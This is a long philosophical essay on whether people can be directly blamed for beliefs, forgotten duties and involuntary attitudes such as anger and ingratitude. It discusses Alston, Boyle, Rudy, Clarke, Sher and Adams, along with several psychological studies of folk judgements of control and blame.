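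Some psychological work suggests that attention is closer to action than it seems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility* describes a model in which unconscious processes score the things a person could attend to by their expected value, and she then rapidly chooses the highest-scoring one. The entry concludes that directing attention is something a person does. But on this model she does not produce the scores, so a lapse that comes from a bad score is still hard to describe as her act.

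What philosophers count as an act has also changed over time. Adams points out that medieval philosophers thought of the will as a faculty of rational desire, and so counted love and hate among its acts. Someone who used "act" in that sense could hold that we are responsible only for acts and still directly blame a man for hating his brother. Adams chooses a narrower sense because modern philosophers who limit responsibility to the voluntary usually mean that we are responsible only for what we control.

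### Whether anyone can decide to believe

Doxastic involuntarism is the view that nobody can believe something simply by deciding to. The philosophers the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites for it include Bernard Williams and William Alston, who argued for it in different ways.

Williams thought that believing at will was impossible in principle. In "Deciding to Believe" (1973), he considers a man who has strong evidence that his son has drowned but badly wants to believe the boy is alive. To believe something is to take it to be true. If the man could acquire beliefs at will, he could acquire this one whether or not it was true, and he would know that he could. But then he could not regard it as information about his son. As soon as he remembered that he had adopted it for comfort, he would see that he had no reason to think the boy was alive.

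Jonathan Bennett later replied to Williams by imagining a community whose members can acquire beliefs at will but immediately forget that they have done so. This story has no obvious contradiction. If Bennett is right, Williams has shown only that a person could not knowingly keep a belief she had chosen without regard to its truth. But real people are not like Bennett's imaginary people, so his reply does little to show that we control our beliefs.

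Alston makes the more modest claim that actual people lack the power to choose what they believe. In a 1988 paper, he asks his readers whether they could start believing, right now, that the United States is still a British colony. A huge reward would give them a motive to believe it, but not the ability. Choice seems more plausible when the evidence is evenly balanced, as when a commander has to deploy his troops based on conflicting reports about the enemy. Alston answers that the commander chooses an assumption to act on, which he can do without believing it.

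A person can sometimes produce a belief immediately. In an example of Richard Feldman's, someone can make herself believe that the light is on by switching it on. Adams discusses a similar case, in which a man could count on making himself angry by thinking about his job. Adams suggests that this anger still fails his test, because the man might think about his job for some other reason and become angry without trying to. The person in Feldman's example directly controls her hand, not her belief. The belief fails the test for the same reason as the anger, since she would also have had it if somebody else had pressed the switch.

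People can still influence what they believe. They can read more widely, avoid a friend who would tell them the truth, or spend years among people who share a faith. These are acts, and according to the regress argument, blame for ignorance traces back to such acts.

Visala (2022), in *Control Over Believing and Doxastic Responsibility*, sets out the involuntarist argument against blame for belief. It holds that praise and blame for believing are appropriate only if we have voluntary control over our believing, and that we have no such control, so they are not appropriate. Volitionists don't need so strong a conclusion. They allow derivative blame for beliefs, so they would say only that *direct* blame requires *direct* control. Critics can accept what Alston says about belief and still reject that requirement. Hieronymi (2008), in *Responsibility for Believing*, rejects the underlying assumption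 that we are responsible only for what is voluntary. She argues that beliefs are among the things for which we are most fundamentally responsible, even though they are not voluntary.

### How much control people think others have

Alston suspected that ordinary people regard beliefs as voluntary, and that this is why they blame one another for unjustified ones. Experiments have since confirmed the first part. In *Folk Attributions of Control and Intentionality Over Mental States*, Cusimano and Goodwin (2017) gave 143 students at the University of Pennsylvania short descriptions of people's behaviour and states of mind, such as a woman believing that she had done well in an exam, and asked them to rate the person's control over each from 1 to 7. Ratings averaged 4.54 for beliefs, compared with 2.51 for reactions such as sneezing and shivering, 5.05 for imagining and 5.98 for intentional acts.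 Intentions, though they are mental states, scored 5.88, not significantly different from intentional acts.

These descriptions gave no context, so the researchers ran a second study with 442 people recruited online. In one of its 30 stories, a student called Katy walks out of a chemistry exam that has gone badly. Different participants read that she shivers in the cold, feels angry at her professor, wants to leave him a poor evaluation, believes that he deserves one, thinks about leaving one, or fills one in on her phone. Of the participants, 146 rated whether characters like Katy had chosen the reaction, 149 rated how much control the characters had over it, and 147 rated whether the characters could choose to stop. The average ratings, again out of 7, were as follows.

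| Type of reaction | Chose it | Had control over it | Could choose to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrollable reaction | 1.67 | 2.09 | 2.03 |
| Emotion | 3.95 | 4.26 | 4.44 |
| Desire | 5.48 | 4.96 | 4.74 |
| Belief | 5.43 | 5.09 | 4.77 |
| Thinking about something | 5.29 | 5.00 | 5.08 |
| Intentional act | 6.45 | 6.32 | 6.08 |

Participants clearly did not think of a belief as something like a sneeze. But the results do not refute Alston. A majority can be wrong about psychology, and a person who says that Katy has a good deal of control over her belief may mean that she could calm down and think again, which Alston would accept. None of the questions was about whether she could change the belief right away, just by choosing to.

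People also think they have less voluntary control over their own beliefs than others have over theirs. *People judge others to have more voluntary control over beliefs than they themselves do* (Cusimano and Goodwin, 2020) reports this finding from seven studies, which had more than 3,500 participants in total, according to the news site PsyPost (Dolan, 2020). The difference remained when the other person was a close friend or partner, and when they held the same belief as the participant. Cusimano and Goodwin explain the difference by what people think about when they answer. Someone considering her own belief thinks of the evidence for it and feels that it leaves her no choice. When she considers someone else's belief, she is more likely to rely on a general idea that people can believe what they like.

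The supplement to that paper describes a public quarrel from 2018 over the same issue. An article by the columnist Megan McArdle argued that bias against conservatives is like other kinds of prejudice. When it came out, she posed a challenge on Twitter much like Alston's, asking her readers to try believing that the sky is red or, if they were liberals, that gay marriage is wrong. Hamilton Nolan replied to the article that conservatives are responsible for their views because conservatism is a choice.

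Cusimano told Dolan that the feeling of having little control is probably closer to the truth, although psychologists have not settled the matter. If he is right, we may blame people for their beliefs partly because we overestimate their control, and defenders of the act principle can explain away some of our readiness to blame. In another experiment, reported in the supplement to a 2019 paper by the same two psychologists, *Lay beliefs about the controllability of everyday mental states*, participants recalled an objectionable belief, desire, emotion or attitude of someone close to them. Those who thought the person had more control also tended to blame the person more. The correlation was 0.54 for emotions but only 0.32 for beliefs, so differences in perceived control accounted for about a tenth of the variation in blame for beliefs. Much of that blame may therefore have some other basis,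 though a correlation cannot show what it is.

*Psychological Freedom, Rationality, and the Naive Theory of Reasoning* (Cusimano, Zorrilla and colleagues, 2024) reports six later experiments, which found that people think others can choose whether to start reasoning but cannot override the belief that their reasoning produces. Participants thought that someone could easily adopt a belief that her evidence supported, but could not reason her way to one that it contradicted unless she could first forget or suppress some of that evidence. This is close to the volitionists' account, in which a person controls how she handles evidence but not what she believes once she has considered it.

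### Whistling carefully

James Montmarquet argues that this control over our thinking gives us direct control over belief. A man who hears a rumour about a colleague can weigh it carefully, or he can accept it because he dislikes her. How careful he is seems to be up to him at that moment, and not only at some earlier time when he might have improved his habits. Montmarquet claims that someone who directly controls how carefully he forms a belief has direct control over forming it, just as someone who directly controls whether she whistles carefully has direct control over her whistling. If so, the man can be directly to blame for a careless belief, and we don't have to look for an earlier act to blame him for.

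Zimmerman replies that whistling is an act, whereas believing is a state. Whistling carefully is performing an act in a certain way, so a person who controls the careful whistling must control the act. Forming a belief carefully means taking care in activities such as listening, comparing reports and looking for another explanation. The man may control all of these activities, but the belief is their result.

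The comparison has a weakness even if we set aside the difference between acts and states, because direct control over how something occurs does not always bring direct control over whether it occurs. A man with a cold can often choose whether to sneeze loudly or into his sleeve, but he can't choose whether to sneeze. Montmarquet would have to show that forming a belief is more like whistling than sneezing in this respect, and Alston's examples suggest that it isn't. A reader can't choose what she concludes about the independence of the United States, however carefully she considers its history.

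Montmarquet may still be right that the man is to blame for something he does when he forms the belief. Accepting a rumour without asking where it came from involves an omission, and the act principle allows direct blame for omissions. The man could therefore be directly to blame for that omission, unless Zimmerman is also right that he must have known he was doing wrong. But he would then be directly to blame for his careless thinking, and only derivatively for the belief.

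### Neither an act nor a mere happening

Zimmerman's reply shows that believing is not an act like whistling, but not that a belief merely happens to the believer, as Rosen claims. Owning a house is neither an act nor something that happens to the owner. It is a state, and states are not events. The real issue is whether a person's beliefs belong to her in a way that her sneezes and bruises do not.

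Adams thinks something similar is true of desires and emotions. They fail his test of control, yet he calls them "responses of ours". He compares a person to a country whose president, courts and businesses act with some independence of one another. We would not hold the country responsible only for what its president does, and he thinks it is just as mistaken to identify a person with the part of her that deliberates and chooses. He even doubts that we would be better off with more control, because our impulses are often better than our principles, and someone who could silence every feeling that conflicted with her principles would easily become a fanatic. The comparison makes it plausible that uncontrolled states can be a person's own. But a country's responsibility for its businesses might depend on its power to regulate them, so defenders of the act principle could accept the comparison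 and say that responsibility for feelings likewise depends on what we do about them.

In "'Making up Your Mind' and the Activity of Reason" (2011), Matthew Boyle makes the stronger claim that believing is itself active. He opposes the view that a person is active only while she thinks a question through, and that the resulting belief then stays in her mind without further activity. If we ask a juror why she believes the defendant is guilty, we want to know what she now takes to show that he is, and not just what happened in her mind when she formed the belief. If she comes to think the evidence is worthless, she normally stops believing he is guilty, without having to take a further step to get rid of the belief.

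Boyle thinks that believing is an activity, even though a belief can last for years. He draws on a distinction from Aristotle. Building a house is a process that aims at a result and ends when the builder achieves it, whereas a person looking at a mountain is already fully seeing it and can go on doing so. On his view, believing is like seeing in this respect, so the juror exercises her power to make up her mind for as long as she believes that the man is guilty, not only when she reaches her verdict. She is similar to the driver in Frankfurt's discussion of bodily movement. The driver guides the car even while she does nothing, because she is ready to correct its course, and the juror is likewise ready to revise her view.

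In "Epistemic Agency: Some Doubts" (2013), Kieran Setiya doubts that we exercise agency in believing something for a reason. He argues that it requires little more than having the right beliefs about what is evidence for what. On this account, the juror believes that the man is guilty and that the fingerprints are evidence of his guilt. Both beliefs are static conditions, and Setiya sees no reason to think that having them together amounts to doing anything. Her beliefs do tend to change with her evidence, but a state can be sensitive to reasons without being an exercise of agency.

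Ordinary examples support both Boyle and Setiya. Most people who believe Canberra is the capital of Australia have forgotten how they learned it, and they go on believing it while asleep. It is strange to call this an activity. The juror's belief looks more active, because she can defend it and would be embarrassed if she could not. Boyle has at least identified an important difference between beliefs and sneezes, since nobody has to give reasons for sneezing. Setiya doubts whether "agency" is the right name for that difference, which is partly a question about how much we want the word to cover.

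The answer matters because two principles are easy to confuse. The act principle limits original responsibility to acts and omissions. A broader principle would limit it to *exercises of agency*, whether or not they are acts. Both rule out original responsibility for a sneeze, and both allow blame for a deliberate lie, but they can disagree about belief. If Boyle is right, a juror who believes in a man's guilt because of his accent is exercising her agency in believing it. Only the act principle would then rule out direct blame for her belief.

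Rosen's remark that beliefs simply happen to us supports only the broader principle that nobody should be directly blamed for what merely happens to her. That principle is plausible, but it leads to the act principle only if acts and omissions are the only exercises of agency, which Boyle denies. A volitionist could reply that direct blame requires direct control, which the juror lacks even if her believing is active, but he would then have to explain why agency alone is not enough. If critics show that believing is an exercise of agency, beliefs become eligible for direct blame, but the critics still have to show that someone deserves it. If Setiya is right, the broader principle excludes beliefs too, and a critic who wants to blame the juror directly for hers has to reject both principles.

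## Forgetting and failing to notice

A person can forget something important without deciding to, wishing anyone harm, or having been careless beforehand. If she is to blame for what happens next, it is hard to find an act that would make her blameworthy. The standard example, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, comes from George Sher's 2009 book *Who Knew?*. Alessandra drives to school on a very hot day to collect her children, with the family's border collie, Sheba, in the back of the van. Picking them up has never taken long, so she leaves Sheba there. Inside, she hears about misbehaviour, an ill-judged punishment and a series of administrative mistakes. She spends several hours indignantly sorting these out and never thinks of Sheba. When she and the children return, Sheba is unconscious from the heat.

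Alessandra seems to be to blame, but neither of the usual explanations fits. One traces the blame to an earlier fault. But she had no reason to expect the delay, and leaving a dog in a van for a couple of minutes does not seem wrong. She could have set an alarm on her phone, though hardly anyone would for such a short errand. The other explanation appeals to the quality of her will, but nothing in the story suggests that she cares too little about Sheba, or about the children, who love the dog. She forgot because she was upset and busy on her children's behalf.

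Rudy gives a case meant to rule out the reply that the agent was already reckless before she forgot, as somemight say of leaving a dog in a hot van at all. Jill is planning a birthday party for her five-year-old son and phones the other parents to ask about food allergies. One father tells her that his daughter is severely allergic to nuts. Jill turns to other tasks, forgets, and puts nuts in the cake, and the girl goes into anaphylactic shock. Jill is not a forgetful person, and she had only one allergy to remember. Rudy thinks that she could reasonably trust her memory, and that nobody would expect her to paint a warning sign above the oven or have her husband text her every ten minutes.

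He does not mention the more obvious precaution of writing "no nuts" on the recipe, which many parents would take. But he has another example for readers who think Jill should have done more. Paul comes home to find his wife on the sofa with red, watery eyes, and he doesn't notice that she has been crying. Paul should have noticed, but there was no precaution he ought to have taken to make sure he would.

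### Duties to find out and norms of awareness

Philosophers called capacitarians think that people like Alessandra, Jill and Paul can be directly to blame. On their view, someone who does wrong unwittingly can be blameworthy if she should have known better and could have. This "should" expresses a norm of awareness, which requires her to have something in mind when it matters. Rosen's procedural obligations, by contrast, are duties of inquiry. Jill did her duty of inquiry when she phoned the parents, but she fell short of a norm of awareness when she mixed the cake.

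Capacitarians derive these norms from ordinary moral ones. Jill must not give the girl nuts, and she can't reliably avoid this unless she bears the allergy in mind, so we can demand that she do so. How much we can demand depends on a person's abilities and circumstances. But volitionists will ask how a person can be at fault for breaking a norm she can't comply with just by choosing to. Rudy, Clarke and Sher give different answers, which have different consequences for the act principle.

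### Control as an unused capacity

Rudy thinks that volitionists have the wrong idea of control. He takes them to believe that a person directly controls an act or omission if and only if she performs it intentionally and fully aware of its moral significance. Nobody forgets intentionally, so on this view it follows almost by definition that nobody directly controls whether she forgets.

He proposes a different definition, which he calls capacitarian control. A person has direct control over something if and only if two conditions hold:

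1. She has the awareness-related and moral abilities needed to make it happen.
2. She has a fair opportunity to exercise those abilities.

Awareness-related abilities include the abilities to remember, to notice things and to think of what is relevant. Moral abilities are the abilities to recognise moral reasons and to choose and act in accordance with them. An opportunity is fair if nothing in the situation seriously interferes with using these abilities or makes using them excessively difficult. The definition does not require the person to use them, and the "something" she controls does not have to be an act.

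On this definition, Jill directly controlled whether she remembered the allergy, so Rudy concludes that she is directly to blame for failing to remember it. Since he denies that remembering is an action, he also concludes that people can be directly responsible for more than acts and omissions. He accepts that they are less blameworthy for such failures than for doing the same wrong knowingly.

We can't observe an ability that someone failed to use, so Rudy has to say when we may assume they had it. He thinks we may presume it of any seemingly normal adult unless we have one of three kinds of evidence to the contrary. We might learn that Alessandra has a neurological disease that damages her memory. We might learn that she nearly always forgets the dog, although in that case she might have had a duty to arrange reminders. Or we might learn that something in her situation, such as complete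 exhaustion, made remembering much harder. The last kind is a problem for Sher's example. Several hours of conflict over her children seriously distracted Alessandra, and that is why she forgot the dog. Sher simply stipulates that the distraction was not overwhelming enough to excuse her.

Rudy's definition lets him stop Rosen's regress without an akratic act. He keeps the excuse premise, so he has to explain why the surgeon is to blame for forgetting the chart. He holds that she is directly to blame if she was able to remember it and nothing interfered. If she was prone to forgetting charts, the blame may trace back to her failure to ask for a reminder, but it can stop there for the same reason. If she could not have remembered any of these duties, we would begin to doubt that she is a responsible agent at all. Rudy accepts that in some cases we will find no source of blame.

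This reply departs from the act principle even further than Rudy explicitly says. He says the surgeon is directly to blame both for forgetting and for not checking the chart. But he also says that Jill is to blame for baking the cake only because she is to blame for her ignorance of the allergy, and by his own definition that makes her responsibility for the baking indirect. If the same is true of the surgeon, then he and Jill are each directly to blame only for failing to remember.

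Rudy also argues that people can have moral obligations to remember things. His opponents reason that a person ought to do only what she can do, and can do only what she can do intentionally, so she has no obligation to remember. Rudy rejects the second premise. In his view, the relevant "can" refers to the kind of control that blame requires, which he thinks he has shown to be capacitarian control. The argument is consistent but gives no independent support to his definition of control. He admits that he has no decisive argument against the volitionist account of control, and he recommends his own to people who want to keep our ordinary judgements of blame.

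### Blame for the omission but not for forgetting

Clarke wants to keep many of the same judgements without giving up the act principle. In one of his cases, Carol cooks breakfast on a hot plate and leaves for work. She always means to turn it off, but this time she forgets, and a fire destroys the apartment and her roommates' belongings. Carol is considerate and isn't usually careless or forgetful, and nothing unusual happened that morning. Clarke thinks she may be directly to blame for not turning off the hot plate, because she was able to turn it off and was capable of remembering to. Something must explain why she did not remember, but the explanation need not excuse her, since, as Clarke puts it, "caused not to" does not imply "prevented".

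He does not think Carol must also be to blame for forgetting. Her forgetting is neither an act nor an omission to act, and she may have had no earlier duty that would have prevented it. He calls it faulty, and compares it to envying a rival, which a person should not do even though not envying isn't an act she can be obliged to perform. In Sher's example, then, Alessandra is directly to blame for leaving Sheba in the van, and her forgetting is a moral fault for which she may not be to blame.

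The distinction between faulty and blameworthy ignorance is the most vulnerable part of this position, and Rudy has criticised it. If Carol is not to blame for forgetting, why doesn't forgetting excuse her? Clarke answers that people are often to blame for acting from a state they are not to blame for being in. A man may be to blame for shouting in anger even if he is not to blame for being angry. Zimmerman objects that an angry man can know that he ought not to shout, whereas Carol cannot know that she ought to turn off the hot plate while she is ignorant of it. Clarke grants the difference but thinks it matters only if direct blame requires awareness of wrongdoing, which is what he and Zimmerman disagree about.

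Zimmerman argues that responsibility requires awareness. In his example, Sam walks past a department store without knowing that its next customer will be its millionth and will win a big prize. He could easily have walked in, but his wife should not blame him for failing to win because, Zimmerman says, he did not know he could win by going in. To test this explanation, Clarke supposes that the couple had learned about the prize from a newspaper article, which said that a sign would go up once the store was one customer short of a million. Sam sees the sign, fails to make the connection, and walks on. He is still unaware that he could win, but now his wife has some reason to complain. Clarke concludes that Sam is excused in the original story because nobody could reasonably have expected him to know about the prize.

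Clarke's version weakens Zimmerman's argument, although it may show only that Sam's wife would be annoyed. Losing a prize through slow-wittedness is not obviously morally wrong, and we can be exasperated with people we don't blame. Clarke makes a similar concession about his own cases. He suggests that resentment of Carol may not be fitting, since she showed no ill will, but that anger may be, because she failed to express concern for her roommates in her actions. Someone who thinks moral blame essentially involves resentment will say that this anger is a milder response than blame.

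### Sher's rejection of the control requirement

Sher agrees with Rosen that becoming aware of something "is not something we do but something that happens to us", but he denies that responsibility requires control. He thinks it requires that the wrongness of an act originate in the person in the right way. This can happen when she knows that the act is wrong and does it anyway. It can also happen when her ignorance falls below the standard for someone in her position and results from the attitudes, dispositions and traits that make her the person she is. Alessandra's lapse came from her concern for her children and her anxiety about conflict. Neither is a moral flaw, and Sher does not think they need to be. When we blame her, we are responding to the whole person from whom the lapse came.

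Several critics reply that this causal connection is too weak to justify blame. Levy accepts that responsibility may require origination but denies that it consists in origination, because the source of Alessandra's lapse reveals nothing bad about her will. Angela Smith thinks people can be directly responsible for failing to notice or remember, but only when the failure is rationally connected to what they value. Michael Moore and Heidi Hurd say it is clear why a conscious choice matters to blame, but not why it should matter that the mechanisms behind a person's choices also produced something she did not choose.

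These objections are strong because Sher counts the speed of a person's inferences, and even the brain mechanisms that produce her thoughts, among her defining features. Almost any slip will come from some such feature. He can reply that only substandard ignorance counts, but then what was wrong with Alessandra's lapse is that it fell below the standard, and its origin in her makes it only hers, not blameworthy. If Sher is right, though, the act principle loses its main support. People usually deny that we can be directly to blame for forgetting because we don't control it, and on his view this lack of control does not matter.

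### An earlier awareness of risk

In *Moral Responsibility for Unwitting Omissions* (2017), Nelkin and Rickless keep the requirements of control and awareness but apply them to a time before the omission. They ground blame for an unwitting omission in a past opportunity to avoid it. To have had such an opportunity, the person must have been aware in a general way that she risked the omission. Unlike the volitionists, they do not require her to have decided anything or exercised her agency at that time.

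On this view, the relevant moment in Alessandra's case is when she got out of the van. If she was aware in a general way that she might get caught up in something at the school and forget Sheba, she could have avoided the risk by taking the dog with her, even if she did not judge that leaving Sheba was wrong. This plausibly explains why she is to blame, and a defender of the act principle can accept it by treating the missed opportunity as an omission.

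The account is less convincing for Jill, and it seems to fail for Paul. Everyone knows that people sometimes forget or overlook things. If that knowledge is enough for blame, nearly every lapse is blameworthy, even those of people who took every sensible precaution. If blame requires awareness of something more specific, Paul is not to blame for overlooking his wife's distress, because he had no hint that he was about to do so. That may be the right result. We could say that Paul's wife is entitled to be hurt, and that he should apologise, without saying that he did anything blameworthy. But then Nelkin and Rickless have not explained the cases that most clearly lack an earlier fault.

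### Whether an unused capacity is control

The most serious objection to Rudy is that being able to remember something does not give a person control over whether she remembers it. A person who controls whether she lifts her arm can lift it by trying. Jill could not have remembered the allergy by trying, because she would already have had to be thinking of it to try. She could have asked herself whether she was forgetting anything. That would have been an act, and it might have brought the allergy to mind, but there was no guarantee that it would. The question would also have had to occur to her, and she could not have made it occur to her by deciding to.

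This objection is weaker against Clarke. Carol could have turned off the hot plate intentionally, with an ordinary movement of her hand. Clarke points out that she might have needed to think of it to do it, but not to be *able* to do it. A pianist who is thinking about something else still has the ability to play a waltz. So exercising Carol's ability would have been an act, whereas no decision of Jill's would have exercised the ability that matters to Rudy's conclusion about her.

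Levy argues that Clarke's view fails too. He thinks we can reasonably demand of a person only what she could do rationally, given what she takes her reasons to be. Clarke discusses this objection using the case of Ann, who is driving an unfamiliar route when she realises how to solve a problem at work. Her attention drops, she runs a stop sign she has not seen, and a passenger in another car dies. As things seem to Ann, she has no reason to stop, so stopping would be a fluke or a malfunction. Clarke replies that she could have returned her attention to the road, seen the sign and then stopped for a good reason. This is true, but Ann also had to realise that her attention had dropped. Clarke says she was capable of realising it, but this is again a capacity she could not have exercised by deciding to. Although Clarke thinks Ann is to blame for an omission, his explanation of why it was reasonable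 to expect better of her relies on the same kind of capacity as Rudy's.

Levy also argues that whether such a capacity works on a given occasion is a matter of chance, and that chance occurrences cannot ground reasonable expectations. Suppose that Alessandra would remember Sheba on nineteen out of twenty afternoons like this one. We can then reasonably expect her to remember in the sense of predicting that she will, but blame depends on expecting it in the sense of demanding it of her. On the twentieth afternoon she has the same ability, opportunity and affection for the dog, but the thought does not come. Apart from remembering, it is hard to say what she should have done differently that afternoon.

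Even the figure of nineteen out of twenty depends on which afternoons we count. She would almost always remember on ordinary trips to the school, but she might hardly ever remember when she spends hours arguing with the staff. If so, it is doubtful that she had the capacity at the time. Sher defines capacities by what a person would do in an appropriate range of similar situations, but he has to say which situations belong in that range. Clarke and Rudy rely more on how the person has performed in the past, which is useful evidence but can mislead. Someone with an excellent memory may often forget things because she doesn't care about them, and someone with a good record may recently have lost the ability.

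Capacitarians can respond that memory is much more closely connected to a person's concerns than an alarm clock is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on empirical approaches discusses a case from Samuel Murray and Manuel Vargas, in which a man promises to buy bourbon on his way to work, starts thinking about a paper he is writing, and drives past the shop. According to the model of attention it describes, unconscious processes should have raised the priority of the bourbon as he approached the shop, but they didn't. Such processes generally respond to a person's aims and to changes in his circumstances, and Murray and Vargas take this responsiveness to be the control that responsibility requires. But the entry points out that the same facts support the opposite verdict. If the unconscious processes gave the bourbon too low a priority by the man's own standards, he directed his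 attention on the basis of a mistake, and ignorance may excuse him.

Rudy himself responds that a person who remembers is exercising her agency, even though she does nothing intentionally. That makes remembering more like the juror's believing, as Boyle describes it, than like a sneeze. This is a good reason to regard Jill's memory as part of her agency, but Jill did not exercise it. To blame her directly, Rudy must also claim that a person can be blameworthy for failing to exercise her agency even when she could not have exercised it by choosing to. Volitionists deny this, and Rudy offers little to persuade them apart from ordinary judgements about people like Jill.

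### Whether the ordinary judgements are reliable

In *Methodological conservatism and the epistemic condition*, Levy rejects this reliance on ordinary judgements and opposes philosophers who count it as a virtue of a theory that it preserves as many of them as possible. He and Matthew Talbert have each proposed an error theory, an explanation of why people would make these judgements even if they were false. They draw on psychological evidence that people who hear about a bad outcome tend to infer that whoever caused it did not care enough. If we blame Alessandra because we assume she was indifferent to the dog, given what happened to Sheba, our blame rests on a mistake.

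Murray, Murray and colleagues, in *Responsibility for Forgetting* (2019), tested how much a forgetful person's concern affects such judgements. They ran three online experiments with 281, 399 and 387 participants. In the first two, Randy promises his wife that he will stop on the way home for ingredients for a friend's birthday cake. He gets some news in a phone call, becomes absorbed in thinking about it, and drives past the only shop that sells the ingredients. In the third, he forgets to submit a form and so cannot travel to a work conference. Each participant read one of four versions, which varied in whether Randy cares a lot or little about the task and whether the phone call is very stressful or much less so. In the second experiment, for example, he learns either that he is losing his job or that he probably won't get a promotion that would have paid for a holiday.

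Participants in the first experiment rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that it was Randy's fault that he did not get the ingredients, that his wife could fairly blame him, and that he should feel guilty. All three average ratings were above the midpoint. In the later experiments, participants instead rated how much fault, blame and guilt he deserved. Low stress and low concern each tended to raise the ratings. The following table gives the percentage of the variation in ratings that each factor accounted for, excluding the variation due to the other factor.

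| | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault: concern | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.9 (not significant) |
| Fault: stress | 1.9 | 8.8 | 29.2 |
| Blame: concern | 3.3 | 3.4 | 0.3 (not significant) |
| Blame: stress | 4.8 | 15.2 | 36.0 |
| Guilt: concern | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| Guilt: stress | 1.3 (not significant) | 11.3 | 29.6 |

In their abstract, Murray and colleagues deny that the level of concern affects judgements of responsibility. In the paper, however, they acknowledge that they did not confirm this hypothesis, and their data show a small effect in most of the comparisons. A safer conclusion is that concern mattered much less than stress, at least in the second and third experiments.

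This is still evidence against the error theory. In the last two experiments, participants who had read that Randy cared a lot rated how much he cared at between 5.5 and 5.9 out of 7 on average. They believed that he cared and still held him at least somewhat responsible. But Levy and Talbert are concerned with what people infer from bad consequences, and the worst outcome in any of the stories was a missed conference. The experiments did not vary how bad the consequences were, so they don't show whether people would infer indifference if a child or a dog had come to harm.

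The effect of stress can also be interpreted in more than one way. Murray and colleagues think that stress reduces blame because it makes remembering harder, as capacitarians would predict. But in the third experiment, Randy learns from the stressful call that his father is in hospital with chest pain, while the other call is about a spare football ticket. Participants may have excused him in the first case because a good son *should* be thinking about his father, not because he was less able to remember the form. Murray and colleagues consider a similar objection, that people treat stress as a sign of what Randy cares about. They reply that his concern for the task should then have made more difference than it did. But his concern for the conference is separate from his concern for his father, so this reply does not fully answer the objection.

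The results also give more support to Clarke than to Rudy. Participants rated Randy's fault and blame for not getting the ingredients or not submitting the form, both of which are omissions. Nobody asked them whether he was to blame for forgetting. A defender of the act principle can therefore accept every rating in the three experiments.

Later experiments suggest that people think about what the forgetful person could have done to prevent the failure. Stanley and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Forgetting and blame*, report seven experiments with 6,181 participants. They found that a person who explains a failure by saying she forgot usually receives more blame, because people tend to think she could and should have prevented it. Forgetting reduced blame when the person had made an effort to remember, or had a cognitive impairment that made remembering harder.

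Capacitarians can easily explain the result about impairment, since an impaired person has less of the relevant capacity. The result about effort fits better with views that look for an act or omission. Someone who tries hard to remember an appointment and still forgets it may have had the same capacity as someone who made no effort, and both failed to use it when it mattered. They differ in what they did, since only one of them tried to remember. A capacitarian could reply that a failed effort is evidence that the person was unable to remember, but she would have to show that participants reasoned this way.

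## Blame for anger, ingratitude and evil beliefs

Jill and Alessandra mean well, so anyone who blames them has to find the fault in a lapse of memory. Unjust anger and ingratitude, by contrast, are plainly bad attitudes, but a person who has them may not have done anything wrong. Adams built the first full modern attack on the act principle around such attitudes in his 1985 essay "Involuntary Sins", which also contains his test of direct voluntary control. In *Responsibility for Rationality*, Schmidt counts Adams among the early opponents of the view that people are only indirectly responsible for their attitudes.

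Adams uses "sin" to mean any act, omission or state that is blameworthy in itself. His argument has no theological premises, although he begins with Jesus's saying that whoever is angry with his brother without cause is liable to judgement, as a murderer is. Adams thinks ordinary morality also blames people for such anger, even though nobody can choose whether to be angry in the way they can choose whether to sit or stand. He concludes that people can deserve blame for what is involuntary. His other examples include jealousy, hatred, contempt, a lack of real concern for other people's welfare, and corrupt beliefs.

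### Three ways to keep the act principle

A defender of the act principle could say that we blame an angry man only for how he behaves, that his anger is voluntary, or that he is to blame for earlier choices that led to it. Adams replies to each suggestion.

Adams challenges the claim that we blame only behaviour by imagining a man who is furious with someone for no good reason but does not hit, insult, shout at or speak ill of them. The man's self-restraint is to his credit, but Adams thinks his anger is still a moral fault. It can also do harm, by souring the relationship and making it impossible for him to think fairly about the other person. Adams holds him responsible for this harm even if it comes only from his being angry.

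Self-righteousness is a stronger example. Two people may wrong each other about equally, although one behaves badly and the other's conduct is almost impeccable. The second is at fault because he wants to be morally above the first and would hate to lose that position. His contempt shows in his face without his knowing it. He is openly self-righteous unless he pretends to be humble, in which case he is insincere. He can't get rid of the motive by deciding to, so nothing he could choose to do would avoid the offence. We also can't say that he consented to the motive by acting on it, because we don't think he should have neglected his duty instead.

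A defender might blame the self-righteous man for small omissions, such as never admitting that he is wrong. But an insincere admission would only be another offence. The other person wants him to change his attitude, and he cannot do that by choosing to.

The suggestion that anger is itself voluntary relies on the broad medieval sense of "will". Adams replies that calling anger an act of will does not give anyone more control over it.

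### The search for an earlier fault

The last suggestion, that blame for a state traces back to earlier choices, is also what volitionists say about ignorance. Adams tests it with the case of a man who realises that he is ungrateful to a woman who has made sacrifices for him. He has made light of her sacrifices, and he even resents them because he hates being indebted to anyone. His attitude seems blameworthy, so we look for the choice that led to it.

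1. Perhaps he treated her badly, and the resulting coldness between them made him less grateful. But he treated her badly because he was already ungrateful, and his later behaviour can't have caused his earlier ingratitude.
2. Perhaps he should have started to fight his ingratitude sooner. But he didn't know about it, and a householder is not to blame for failing to get rid of termites that he had no reason to suspect.
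3. Unlike the householder, he should have known. But he failed to notice, presumably, because he cared more about having a good opinion of himself than about knowing the truth. That is another fault he did not choose.

This search resembles Rosen's regress. If it never reaches an act the person knew was wrong, Rosen concludes that the person is not to blame, while Adams concludes that blame for ingratitude never depended on an earlier wrong. The choice between them depends on whether we are more confident that ingratitude is blameworthy or that blame must begin with an act. Many real cases are also less clear-cut than this one. If the man once noticed a flash of resentment and chose not to think about it, a volitionist could blame him for that choice.

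Adams argues that even when there is an earlier fault, it may be too small to account for the blame. Someone might stay too long in a situation that leaves him embittered, cynical about morality and full of racist resentment. Staying may have been only slightly imprudent, and if he had come out unharmed, we might have thought it a successful gamble. So we must be blaming him chiefly for the resentment. This argument is weaker than the last, since people often blame someone heavily for the results of a small fault, such as a driver who glances at her phone and kills a pedestrian. But Adams also notices that bad motives differ from other results of our choices. Hating someone for another day seems to be a new offence, whereas a man who blinds himself through carelessness does not commit a new offence each day he stays blind.

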